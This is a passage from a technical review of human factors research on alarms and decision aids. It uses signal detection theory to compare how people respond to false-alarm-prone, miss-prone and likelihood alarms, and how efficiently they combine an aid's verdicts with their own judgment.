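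Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, added an analysis of how people ought to respond. Alarm compliance should depend on the positive predictive value (PPV), the chance that there is an event when the alarm sounds. Alarm reliance should depend on the negative predictive value (NPV), the chance that there is no event when it is silent. The best-criterion rule shows why. Let K be the stake when there is no event divided by the stake when there is one. A person who also has some evidence of their own should then use these two criteria for the task judgment:

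after an alarm: β* = K × (1 − PPV)/PPV

after silence: β* = K × NPV/(1 − NPV)

The first line does not include NPV and the second does not include PPV, so if an alarm begins to miss more events while its ratio of false to true alarms stays the same, people should check more often during silence but respond to alarms as before. However, the rule treats each decision in isolation. Someone with several tasks has limited attention, and frequent alarms can use it up whatever their predictive value.

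Signal detection theory can also be used to measure the two responses as shifts from the person's criterion without an aid. Alarm compliance is how far the criterion falls after an alarm, and alarm reliance is how far it rises after silence. The radiologist's criterion (c) was 0.24 without the aid, −0.77 on flagged scans and +0.77 on unflagged ones, so alarm compliance is 1.01 and alarm reliance is 0.53. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* recommends comparing such values with the optimal ones, since a large shift may be more than is optimal.

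### Do false alarms damage both responses?

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people keep the two responses separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. The gauge left its safe range in half of the 80 trials, and the students had to press a key when it did. Three of the four groups had an aid that announced failures aloud. The researchers told students with an imperfect aid which kind of error to expect.

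| Group | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Correct silences | Students' d′ | Response time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.91 s (matching trials) |
| Perfect aid | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 3.20 | 0.41 s |
| False-alarm-prone aid | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 2.04 | 1.69 s |
| Miss-prone aid | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 | 2.61 | 0.37 s |

The two imperfect aids had the same sensitivity, and each was right on 48 of the 80 trials. They differed only in their thresholds. The aid with the very low threshold had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 56% and a negative predictive value (NPV) of 100%, while the aid with the very high threshold had a PPV of 100% and an NPV of 56%.

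Students with the miss-prone aid behaved as they should according to Meyer's analysis. They responded to its alarms as fast as students with a perfect aid did, and they largely disregarded its silences, catching 95% of the failures it missed. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid were slow to respond to alarms, as expected, but they also seemed to distrust its silences, even though it never missed a failure.

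The evidence for that distrust comes from the joystick task. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error at the start of each trial, before any failure or alarm, when students with an aid that never missed had no need to look at the gauge. Average error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone one, but the difference was not statistically significant. For the other groups, the report gives 131 with the perfect aid and 98 with no aid, yet describes the perfect aid as an improvement. Lower error is better, so the two figures are probably swapped. Whether or not they are, students with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked significantly worse than students with the perfect one on trials with no failure and no alarm.

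Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The first is that the false-alarm-prone aid interrupted people far more often. The second is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so they may lower trust in the aid as a whole. The third is that people may look at the gauge early to be ready to judge the alarm when it comes. This last reason deserves some weight, because the aid raised an alarm on 72 of 80 trials and nearly half of those alarms were false. Looking early would be sensible for someone who expects to have to check. It did not make responses faster, though, and Dixon and colleagues suspect that students checked the gauge again after each alarm.

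People can respond slowly to alarms and still be swayed by them too much. Students reported a failure after 93% of true alarms from the false-alarm-prone aid, but also after 35% of false ones. Those average rates put their criterion after an alarm at about −0.55. With a PPV of 56%, equal stakes and the unaided d′ of 3.03, the best criterion was about −0.07, so the students were too willing to report a failure after an alarm. Response time and criterion are both common measures of alarm compliance, but here the slow responses suggest low compliance while the criterion suggests too much.

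An eye-tracking study found that pilots hesitated more over alerts from an aid prone to false alarms. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), student pilots flew a simulated drone while searching the ground for targets and monitoring gauges for ten system failures. When an alert came while they were inspecting an image, they took an average of 4.5 seconds to look at the gauges with a perfect aid, 4.0 seconds with a miss-prone aid and 16 seconds with a false-alarm-prone aid. Pilots with no aid did not take much longer, looking 19 seconds after a failure. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid then examined the gauges for about seven seconds longer before responding than those with the perfect aid.

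The same recordings suggest that false alarms also weaken reliance on alarms. During quiet periods, pilots spent 5.7% of their time looking at the gauges with the perfect aid, 11.3% with the false-alarm-prone aid, 13.0% with no aid and 18.6% with the miss-prone aid. The false-alarm-prone aid therefore saved them almost no monitoring compared with having no aid. However, it also missed one of the ten failures, so some monitoring was reasonable. Each imperfect aid made only four errors in all.

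### When the aid makes both kinds of error

Each aid in the gauge experiment made only one kind of error, which may have made the contrast between alarms and silences unusually obvious. This also prevents a full analysis with signal detection theory. The miss-prone aid never gave a false alarm, so researchers cannot calculate participants' false alarm rate or criterion after its alarms.

In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler had sixty students look for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits, each shown for two seconds. A red cue before the image indicated that the target was present, and a green cue that it was absent, but either could be wrong. Some blocks had no cues, which gave each student an unaided criterion for comparison. The target was present half the time, and students lost ten points for either a miss or a false alarm.

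| Group | PPV (red cue) | NPV (green cue) | d′ of the cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reliable green cue | 90% | 75% | 1.93 |
| More reliable green cue | 90% | 95% | 3.03 |
| Less reliable red cue | 75% | 90% | 1.93 |
| More reliable red cue | 95% | 90% | 3.03 |

Comparing the first two groups tests alarm compliance, because their red cues were equally good. Their criteria fell after a red cue by amounts that did not differ significantly. Comparing the last two groups tests alarm reliance, because their green cues were equally good. In these groups, students whose red cues were right 95% of the time raised their criterion after a green cue, but students whose red cues were right only 75% of the time did not.

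One group made a serious mistake: because the system was often wrong when it indicated that a target was present, they also disregarded its good evidence that a target was absent. A green cue that is right 90% of the time has a β* of 9 when the stakes are equal. The students' unaided d′ was about 1.2, so the best response to the green cue was to raise the criterion by about 1.8, whichever red cue they had.

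With targets in half the images, lowering the PPV while holding the NPV fixed also lowered the cue's overall sensitivity, from 3.03 to 1.93, so students may have been reacting to a system they judged poor as a whole. But sensitivity fell just as far when the green cues were made less reliable, and alarm compliance held up. If students had a single general level of trust in the system, alarm compliance would have fallen there too. With 15 students in each group, though, a small effect of green-cue errors on alarm compliance could have gone unnoticed.

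Every image came with a visible cue, and students learned after every trial whether they had been right. False alarms were therefore no easier to notice than misses, so a difference in noticeability cannot explain the result. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, likewise cite evidence that people make less use of false-alarm-prone aids even when both kinds of error look alike. They tested another possible explanation, that people prefer an aid with the same bias as their own, but found no such preference in a simulated baggage search.

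Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so any sign of a fault in the system makes them unwilling to accept an all-clear. They cite an earlier experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses sharply reduced alarm reliance, while PPV had to fall much further before alarm compliance suffered. On this account, alarm reliance is easily reduced, and false alarms are only one cause. The scoring gave students no reason to fear misses more, but they may already have had that fear before the experiment.

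### Are false-alarm-prone systems always worse?

Wickens and Colcombe found that pilots did better with an alert that had a lower threshold, although the experiments above might suggest that designers should raise thresholds. In each of their two experiments, 12 student pilots performed a tracking task similar to flying and watched a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. The alert in the first experiment produced equal numbers of false alarms and misses. The alert in the second produced four false alarms for every miss and had only slightly better sensitivity. Pilots with the second alert detected conflicts much better, with a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89, and had lower tracking error.

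The predictive values help reconcile this with the gauge experiment. The lower threshold reduced the PPV only from about 78% to 70%, whereas the PPV in the gauge experiment was 56%. Silence also became more trustworthy, so pilots could spend less time looking at the traffic display. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to rare events, where the PPV may be far below 50%.

They also admit that they can't fully explain so large a gain. Pilots sometimes responded more slowly to the false-alarm-prone alert, and the delay may have helped because a conflict becomes clearer as the aircraft approach. The two experiments also used different pilots, which adds to the uncertainty.

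Research on drivers is also mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that people ignored warning sounds once these included false alarms, in both the more and the less reliable versions. Some earlier simulator studies it reviews found that drivers complied less with systems prone to false alarms, while others found similar compliance across false alarm rates. One found a benefit, because drivers who ignored an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a hazard. The false alarm rate alone does not predict how people will respond, which also depends on how common hazards are, the consequences of a needless response, and whether the person can see the hazard without help.

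### Alarms that state a likelihood

A yes-or-no alarm gives the same signal for a reading just above its threshold as for one far above it. A likelihood alarm partly distinguishes between them by using several levels, such as a yellow warning for a possible event and a red alarm for a probable one. Designers hope that people will respond to the red alarms and spend less effort on the yellow ones.

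Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk gave alarms of this kind to two of their groups in the chemical plant. All three systems had a d′ of 1.7 and alerted for the same 68 containers.

| System | Alert | Share that are right | Alerts followed by a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three-stage (green, yellow, red) | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four-stage (green, yellow, amber, red) | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
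| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students with the likelihood alarms did not respond to significantly more or fewer alerts, but they chose better which ones to respond to. Because they could not inspect the containers, their errors can be estimated from the table. Needless repairs would fall from about 22 with the yes-or-no alarm to 10 with three stages and 9 with four. Missed faults would fall from about 14 to 12 and 10, respectively. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk found a significant drop in needless repairs but no significant drop in misses. With 44 students in three groups, they could easily have failed to detect a difference of a few misses.

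Wiczorek and Manzey also describe an earlier experiment of theirs that showed the same pattern. People followed about 70% of alarms from a yes-or-no system, but 99% of red alarms and 31% of yellow warnings from a three-stage likelihood alarm. The likelihood alarm also helped them with their other task in this experiment, but not in the later one.

The extra levels may not explain why the four-stage system helped. Students followed most amber alerts and hardly any yellow ones, so they may have treated the four levels as two. A yes-or-no alarm with its threshold between yellow and amber would give 34 alarms, about 68% of them correct. If people followed every one, they would repair about 23 of the 30 faulty containers, compared with about 16 under the low threshold. The person and machine together would miss fewer faults even though the machine alone would miss more, which is the kind of interaction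 Sorkin and Woods predicted. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk cite some evidence that a stricter threshold makes people more willing to follow alarms without increasing total misses.

In the cockpit experiments, by contrast, Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from a three-level alert. Pilots using it were no better at detecting conflicts, and in the first experiment their tracking was slightly worse. The disadvantage was clearest with visual alerts, when pilots had to distinguish red from amber while busy with another visual task.

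One difference from the chemical plant is that the pilots could see the traffic for themselves. A graded alert adds less when a person can check each case, because a careful look will often settle whether an uncertain alert is correct. But this can't be the whole explanation. Wickens and Colcombe cite a 1988 experiment by Sorkin and colleagues in which a likelihood alarm improved monitoring when the other task was hard, and a 2002 study in which graded information improved visual search.

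*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) reports an experiment on whether the best alarm format depends on the aid's accuracy. Students searched simulated X-ray images of subway baggage for knives, guns and other prohibited items, which appeared in 30% of the images. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Each student used both a yes-or-no alarm and a likelihood alarm with four messages: "Danger", "Warning", "Possible safe" and "Safe".

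With the yes-or-no alarm, students' d′ was higher than that of the aid alone at all three levels of accuracy, by about 70%, 41% and 11%. With the likelihood alarm, students did worst when the aid was most accurate, at 90%. Their average d′ in that group was 1.87, compared with about 2.84 with the yes-or-no alarm and 2.56 for the aid alone. The two formats differed significantly only in that group. Zhou concludes that a likelihood alarm suits a less reliable aid and a yes-or-no alarm a more reliable one.

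Each group had only six people, far too few to support a design rule. Zhou recruited 21 students, analysed 18 and explained only one of the three exclusions. That student was less accurate than the aid, so the exclusion makes the remaining students look better compared with it.

The size of the drop is also hard to explain. At 90% accuracy, "Warning" and "Possible safe" appeared on only about 16 of every 100 images, and a student could have recovered the yes-or-no alarm's advice by reading "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe". For an unbiased observer, a fall in d′ from 2.84 to 1.87 means about ten more errors per 100 images. If the uncertain messages accounted for all of these, students would have made ten extra errors on just 16 images. Either the graded messages also worsened their judgment of the clear cases, or much of the drop was chance. Scoring the uncertain images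 separately, with many more participants, would show which explanation is right.

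## How do people combine an aid's judgment with their own?

The students in the chemical plant experiment could not inspect the containers, so they could only follow an alarm or ignore it. A radiologist or baggage screener can also examine the image, so the person and the aid each provide evidence about the same case. Someone who combined this evidence well would make fewer errors than either would alone. In most experiments, people with a good aid do better than they would without it but worse than the aid alone.

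### The contingent criterion model

Robinson and Sorkin's contingent criterion model (1985) is the usual account of how people use an aid that answers yes or no. The person uses a looser criterion after the aid gives a "yes" and a stricter one after a "no", as the radiologist did with flagged and unflagged scans. In the model, the aid's answer changes how much evidence the person requires to say "yes", but not the evidence they see.

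Suppose a person sorts images into mostly orange and mostly blue, with orange as the signal. The two colours are equally common, and the two kinds of error are equally bad. Working alone, the person has a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion, and is right 84% of the time. The aid is right on 93% of the images of each colour, which gives it a d′ of 2.95.

After the aid indicates "orange", the odds that the image really is orange are 93 to 7. By the best-criterion rule, the person should answer "orange" unless their own evidence favours blue by more than those odds, so β is 7/93, or 0.075. After "blue", β is 93/7, or 13.3. Since c = ln β/d′, the two criteria are:

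c after "orange" = −2.59/2 = −1.29

c after "blue" = +2.59/2 = +1.29

The aid recognises 93% of the orange images, and on those the person uses the loose criterion. On the 7% it gets wrong, the person uses the strict one. The hit rate is the average of the two cases, and the false alarm rate follows in the same way from the blue images:

H = 0.93 × Φ(1 + 1.29) + 0.07 × Φ(1 − 1.29) = 0.93 × 0.989 + 0.07 × 0.385 = 0.947

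F = 0.07 × Φ(−1 + 1.29) + 0.93 × Φ(−1 − 1.29) = 0.07 × 0.615 + 0.93 × 0.011 = 0.053

The final decisions therefore have a joint d′ of z(0.947) − z(0.053) = 3.23 and are right 94.7% of the time. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the same steps for any aid.

Over 1,000 images, the aid alone would make 70 errors. The person corrects 27 of them but wrongly overrules the aid on 10 of the other 930 images, so together they make 53 errors. Working alone, the person would have been right on about 59 of the 70 images the aid got wrong. They correct fewer than half of those 59 because they don't know which images the aid got wrong, and they need strong evidence before disagreeing with such a reliable aid.

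Accuracy depends heavily on the size of the shift. If the person moves the criterion only half as far, to −0.65 and +0.65, they correct about 45 of the aid's errors but overturn about 46 of its correct answers. Their accuracy is then just under 93%, about the same as if they had copied the aid.

### How much can an aid add?

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best joint d′ for many combinations of person and aid. The gain over the better of the two is largest when they are about equally good. A person with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time on an evenly balanced task. An equally good aid can raise their d′ to about 1.3, or 74% correct, while an aid with a d′ of 0.5 can raise it only to 1.08. With an aid whose d′ is 2, the best joint d′ is about 2.06, which makes the pair less than one percentage point more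 accurate than the aid alone.

They also give a formula that closely approximates these results:

best joint d′ ≈ √(d′h² + d′a² − 0.3 × d′h × d′a)

where d′h belongs to the human and d′a to the aid. For the orange and blue images it gives 3.31, slightly above the exact 3.23.

When a person and an aid differ greatly in ability, combining their judgments can help only a little but can hurt a lot. Someone who gives a poor aid too much weight can perform worse than they would alone, and someone who gives an excellent aid too little weight will make the pair perform worse than the aid would alone. Meyer and Kuchar conclude that designers should have to show a benefit before they add an aid to a person's task or a person to an aid's task.

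That is a reasonable demand, but an aid can also help in ways that this calculation leaves out. It might reduce the effort a task takes, free attention for something else, or direct the search. Meyer and Kuchar describe a 1977 experiment by Murrell in which people looked for one longer line among 16. Cues helped when they indicated which group of lines to search, but a "yes" alone did not.

### Other ways to combine two judgments

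The contingent criterion model assumes that the person gets only a yes or a no. If the aid also reports how strong its evidence is, the person can do better. Put both sources of evidence on scales with a standard deviation of 1, and add them with weights a and b. The peaks of the combined curves are then a × d′h + b × d′a apart, and if the two sources' noise is unrelated, the combined standard deviation is √(a² + b²). Dividing the first by the second gives the joint d′. It is greatest when each source's weight is proportional to its own d′:

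optimal weighting: d′ = √(d′h² + d′a²)

Equal weights give a slightly lower figure unless the two are equally good:

uniform weighting: d′ = (d′h + d′a)/√2

Other strategies are much cruder. A person who knows that the aid is better can copy it every time. A person can also copy it on a random share of cases and decide alone on the rest. In probability matching, that share equals the aid's accuracy. In the coin-flip model, the person settles each disagreement at random, which has the same effect as copying the aid half the time.

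| Rule | How the person uses the aid | Joint d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Adds the two strengths of evidence, each weighted by its source's d′ | 3.57 | 96.3% |
| Uniform weighting | Adds the two strengths of evidence with equal weights | 3.50 | 96.0% |
| Best contingent criteria | Shifts the criterion by 1.29 in the direction of the aid's verdict | 3.23 | 94.7% |
| Deferring to the better party | Copies the aid every time | 2.95 | 93.0% |
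| Probability matching | Copies the aid on 93% of cases | 2.86 | 92.4% |
| Coin flip | Copies the aid on 50% of cases | 2.41 | 88.6% |

The values are for the person with a d′ of 2 and the 93% aid. Equal weights lower performance very little here, so a person with only a rough idea of how good the aid is could still do very well with graded evidence.

Random copying always produces an accuracy between the person's and the aid's, so it can never beat the better of the two. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) argues more generally that weighing up an aid's advice is counterproductive unless users can recognise the situations in which the aid or they themselves are likely to be wrong. Users who cannot do this would do better to routinely accept the advice or routinely ignore it. The contingent criterion strategy avoids this problem because the strength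 of the person's own evidence varies from case to case, and the person overrules the aid only when that evidence is strong.

Comparing d′ alone can mislead. If the pair answers "orange" whenever either of them thinks the image is orange, the hit rate is 98.9%, the false alarm rate is 21.8%, and d′ is 3.07, which is higher than the aid's d′. But accuracy is only 88.6%, the same as with the coin flip, because always answering "orange" in a disagreement is right half the time. Nearly all the errors are false alarms, and under the d′ formula such a lopsided pair of rates implies good discrimination with an extreme criterion.

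### What people did with a 93% aid

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) compared people's performance with these rules. In three experiments, 40, 37 and 36 participants judged whether random-dot images were mostly orange or mostly blue. The dominant colour made up about 52% of the pixels. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid, after practising both ways. The aid had a d′ of 3, and its verdict appeared before the image. The researchers told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time, and participants learned after each image whether they had answered correctly.

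In the first experiment, the aid gave its verdict with a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". In the second, it gave only the verdict. The third experiment restored the number and added scoring, with five points gained for each correct answer and five lost for each error.

| | Unaided H and F | Aided H and F | Gain in d′ from the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and strength | 0.82; 0.14 | 0.90; 0.10 | 0.48 |
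| Verdict only | 0.83; 0.13 | 0.89; 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Verdict and strength, with points | 0.82; 0.14 | 0.90; 0.10 | 0.58 |

With the aid, people improved from about 84% correct to about 90%, but they would have reached 93% by copying all of its judgments. They knew how accurate the aid was and got feedback on every trial, so a lack of information about its accuracy can't explain the shortfall.

With all three experiments combined, average d′ was 1.00 below what optimal weighting predicts, 0.69 below the best contingent criteria, 0.29 below deferring to the better party and 0.27 above the coin-flip model. Probability matching came closest, with a predicted d′ that was 0.11 too high, and the 95% interval for that difference just included zero.

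Probability matching predicted roughly the right number of errors, but people's criteria shifted much less than it implies. Someone who copies the aid on 93% of cases would appear to shift their criterion by almost 2 in each direction. In a fitted model, participants' criteria averaged about −0.54 after "orange" and +0.60 after "blue", when the best values were −1.19 and +1.19. Even someone who flipped a coin to decide whether to copy the aid would have shown larger shifts. Probability matching therefore doesn't describe how people decide, though Bartlett and McCarley suggest it may still help a designer who wants a rough forecast of aided performance.

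On average, people shifted their criteria about half as far as they should have. By the earlier calculation, a typical person who shifted that far would have been nearly as accurate as the aid, which scored 93%, but the group scored about 90%. The gap may exist because people differed in skill and in how far they shifted, and those who shifted very little lost more accuracy than others gained. Criteria that varied from one image to the next would also lower accuracy.

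The strength numbers brought no detectable benefit. The gain in d′ was 0.07 smaller with them than without them (95% interval for the difference, 0.41 smaller to 0.27 larger). In theory, graded evidence could have added about 0.31, so the data suggest that people did not use it fully, but they don't rule out a modest gain.

A simple rule would have let participants do better. When an aid has a d′ of 3, its evidence is strong for most images. Strengths below 0.5 would appear on about 14% of trials, and those trials would include two-thirds of the aid's errors. A person with an unaided d′ of 2 who decided alone on those images and copied the aid on the others would be right 95.6% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the best possible use of the aid's verdicts without the strengths. Bartlett and McCarley mention a heuristic of this kind and suspect that people avoided the effort of reading and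 remembering the numbers. However, the participants didn't know the scale. They learned from the instructions that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right, but not that "2.14" meant odds of about 600 to 1.

### Is the problem specific to aids?

People can combine judgments much more efficiently than this. In *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, Sorkin (2002) reports experiments in which teams of 5 to 15 people looked for signals in noisy graphical displays. The teams' efficiency, measured as the squared ratio of actual to ideal d′, reached 0.8 or more in some conditions. The aided participants in the orange and blue task scored a little over 0.5 on the same measure. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, McCarley (2020) also reports that people working with an aid were substantially less efficient than pairs of people.

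Another of Sorkin's experiments weakens the obvious explanation, a general distrust of machines. Individuals saw estimates from 3 to 17 simulated team members, and they weighted these estimates and their own in a way that was close to ideal. This may be because the estimates came from the same kind of task as their own and appeared together on a graph, which made them easy to compare. A colour verdict followed by an unexplained number is harder to compare with one's own impression of an image. This is only a guess, because the tasks also differed in many other ways.

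More realistic tasks have not produced better results. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), people used a 93% reliable aid to search X-ray images of bags for a knife. Three experiments varied when the aid's judgment appeared, how common the target was, and how certain people were about what it would look like. Performance was similar in all three. It was closest to the coin-flip model and even further from the ideal than in the dot task. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024), Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues reanalysed five experiments in which people used a facial recognition system to help judge whether two photographs showed the same face. People with the system consistently did worse than the system alone, and their performance was again closest to the least efficient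 models.

### Why better aids lead to bigger losses

People use poor aids more efficiently than good ones. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved performance, but people came close to the best possible result with the 60% aid and fell far short of it with the 96% aid.

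The same habit can produce both results. Suppose a person with an unaided d′ of 2 always shifts the criterion by 0.4 to favor the aid's verdict, however good the aid is.

| Aid's accuracy | Person alone | Shift of 0.4 | Best possible shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84.1% | 84.2% | 84.6% |
| 85% | 84.1% | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| 96% | 84.1% | 91.2% | 96.7% |

Ignoring the 60% aid would leave accuracy only half a percentage point below the best achievable, so almost any cautious strategy looks efficient. With the 96% aid, the same modest shift leaves accuracy more than five points below the best achievable. High efficiency with a poor aid therefore doesn't show that people have judged its quality well.

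A harder task has a similar effect because it lowers the person's d′. With the 93% aid, someone with a d′ of 2 should shift their criterion by 1.29, but someone with a d′ of 1 should shift it by 2.59, which amounts to copying the aid. If both shift by 0.65, the first person's accuracy is about two percentage points below their best possible, and the second's is more than eight points below.

Both effects appeared in the diagnostic-aid experiment by Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues, which divided 127 participants between aids of different reliability and tasks of different difficulty. The loss in accuracy was substantial, and the researchers attribute it to people not increasing their dependence on the aid enough as it improved or as their own task became harder. This is a problem for designers, because each improvement to an aid raises people's achievable accuracy more than their actual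 accuracy.

### Shifting too little, or copying some of the time?

Two habits could explain why people fall short. They may have a sluggish criterion, which moves in the right direction on every case but not far enough. Or they may defer to the aid on some cases, copying its judgment without using their own evidence, and ignore it on the rest.

Overall accuracy can't distinguish a person who shifts their criterion from one who copies the aid at random. With the 93% accurate aid, a person with a d′ of 2 who shifts the criterion by only 0.35 is right 90% of the time. A person with the same d′ who copies the aid on a random two-thirds of the images, using their own judgment on the rest, is right equally often. However, they overrule the aid on different images. Suppose the aid indicates "orange" but the image looks clearly blue, with evidence about seven times as probable for a blue image as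 for an orange one. The first person will always answer "blue", while the second will do so only a third of the time. If the image looks only very slightly blue, the first person will always go along with the aid, while the second will still overrule it a third of the time.

Models of the two habits fitted the data from Bartlett and McCarley's dot experiments almost equally well. The deference model did so only if people's rates of copying the aid were spread evenly from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley thought it unlikely that people would have no common tendency, so they leaned towards the sluggish criterion.

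Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, then ran two experiments in which people judged numerical readings, with an easier task for some groups and a harder one for others. They fitted a model of each habit and a third model, a mixture, in which people switch at random between the two from trial to trial. The mixture fitted best, but it can also fit a wider range of data than either habit alone. The result is therefore stronger evidence that people don't stick to one strategy than that they switch at random. They may, for example, copy the aid when they are tired or when the reading looks difficult.

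Response times give some independent support for switching. In Kneeland and Houpt (2021), *Do people use all information when making decisions with an automated aid?*, people judged lengths under time pressure with a reliable but imperfect aid. Their response times suggested that they stopped after consulting one source of information, but their answers over the whole experiment depended on both the aid and the lengths. Kneeland and Houpt suggest that people may have alternated between the two. That could be sensible under time pressure, and people with longer to decide may behave differently.

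A person with a sluggish criterion might benefit from giving the aid more weight on every case, but someone who copies some of its verdicts and ignores others may already agree with it often enough and might instead need to choose better when to agree.

### Self-confidence, trust and feedback

A common explanation for underusing good aids is that people compare their trust in the aid with their confidence in themselves and go with whichever is higher. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested this with 80 students who used the length of bars on a screen to judge whether products were intact or faulty. Working alone, the students averaged a d′ of 1.79. Half of them then worked with a better aid (d′ of 2.6, right 90% of the time) and half with a worse one (d′ of 1.05, right 70% of the time). Everyone received feedback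 during training, but only half of each group received it during the 200 aided experimental trials.

With the better aid, feedback raised the joint d′ from 2.00 to 2.48, still below the aid's 2.6. Without feedback, the students did not do significantly better than they had alone. With the worse aid, the joint d′ was about 1.6 with or without feedback, significantly below the students' unaided level.

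Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that students with the worse aid should have ignored it, since it could not increase their sensitivity. The contingent criterion model implies otherwise, because a weaker aid still provides some information. If the aid's errors were unrelated to the students' own, the students could have reached a d′ of about 1.98 by shifting their criterion by 0.47 after each verdict.

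Their average shifts were close to that. The table compares the d′ each group achieved with the joint d′ that its average shift should have produced for a person whose own d′ stayed at 1.79.

| Group | Average shift | Best shift | d′ expected from the average shift | Actual d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better aid, feedback | 1.15 | 1.23 | 2.83 | 2.48 |
| Better aid, no feedback | 0.70 | 1.23 | 2.66 | 2.00 |
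| Worse aid, feedback | 0.55 | 0.47 | 1.98 | 1.61 |
| Worse aid, no feedback | 0.35 | 0.47 | 1.97 | 1.60 |

All four groups did worse than a steady criterion shift of that size would imply, so shifting the criterion too little can't fully explain their performance. Copying some of the aid's verdicts at random would produce this kind of shortfall. A student with a d′ of 1.79 who copied the worse aid on 22% of trials would have a joint d′ of about 1.6 and an apparent shift of 0.36, very close to the group without feedback. The same calculation fits the better aid less well. The averages also obscure differences between students, which were large for the better aid without feedback. Tiredness may also have lowered the students' own sensitivity, because the aided trials always came after the unaided ones and were more than three times as numerous.

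Comparing students' trust in the aid with their confidence in themselves explained little about how much they used it. Students rated their confidence in themselves at 3.48 out of 5 and their trust in the better aid at 3.35, although the aid was clearly more accurate than they were. But students who were more confident in themselves did not use the aid less. Students also trusted the worse aid (2.53) much less than themselves but still used it. Trust after training predicted both later reliance on the aid's all-clears (r = 0.31) and the joint d′ (r = 0.32). However, those correlations appear to pool students across the two aids, so they may arise because the better aid would have raised trust, reliance and performance.

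Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat the aid as a teammate, and so feel obliged to take some advice even from a poor aid and to contribute something themselves even when the aid is excellent. This would explain why people give poor aids too much weight and good aids too little, though the experiment didn't test it.

In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) reached a different conclusion about self-confidence. People responded too little to an AI's predictions, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information and, to a lesser extent, because they underestimated the AI. The two findings can be reconciled, because a confidence rating of 3.5 out of 5 doesn't correspond to a definite level of accuracy. Two students who give that rating may have very different beliefs about how often they are right. A weak link between such ratings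 and behaviour is therefore poor evidence that overconfidence doesn't matter.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. This violates the assumption behind every rule in the earlier table that the person's own d′ is the same with the aid as without it. The best policy in their study was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and to give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's full prediction. This is close to the simple rule for the orange and blue images, except that the system applies it rather than the person.

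### When the person and the aid make the same mistakes

The benchmarks also assume that the aid's errors are unrelated to the person's once the true state is known. This was true for the orange and blue images because the researchers drew the aid's evidence at random from two bell curves, regardless of how a particular image looked. Real aids often use the same data as the person, so the aid's errors and the person's can overlap, as in Sorkin and Woods's model.

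Sorkin's formula for an ideal team allows for such overlap. Let ρ be the correlation between the noise in the person's evidence and the noise in the aid's. For a team of two, the formula reduces to

d′ = √[(d′h² + d′a² − 2ρ × d′h × d′a)/(1 − ρ²)]

For a person with a d′ of 2 and the 93% aid, optimal weighting gives a combined d′ of 3.57 when the correlation ρ is 0, 3.23 when it is 0.25 and 3.01 when it is 0.5, compared with 2.95 for the aid alone. When ρ is about 0.68, the ratio of the person's d′ to the aid's, the person's evidence adds nothing. At higher correlations the combined d′ rises again, but getting that benefit would require the person to use their own evidence to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the aid's evidence, which is hardly realistic.

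In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and Elrif (1997) had people monitor a system with an automatic alarm while doing a tracking task. The alarm's information was independent of theirs, partly shared or fully shared. The results confirmed the main prediction that the more information the person and the alarm shared, the lower their combined sensitivity would be. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, particularly when the information overlapped, which Elvers and Elrif thought was more typical of real life.

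Some of the apparent inefficiency in how people use an aid may come from the benchmark. If a researcher assumes that the person's errors and the aid's are independent when they overlap, even someone who makes the best possible use of the aid will seem to fall short. But overlap can't explain why people do worse than the aid alone. Someone who copied the aid's every verdict would match its performance however much the errors overlapped, so people who do worse must have overruled it too often when it was right.

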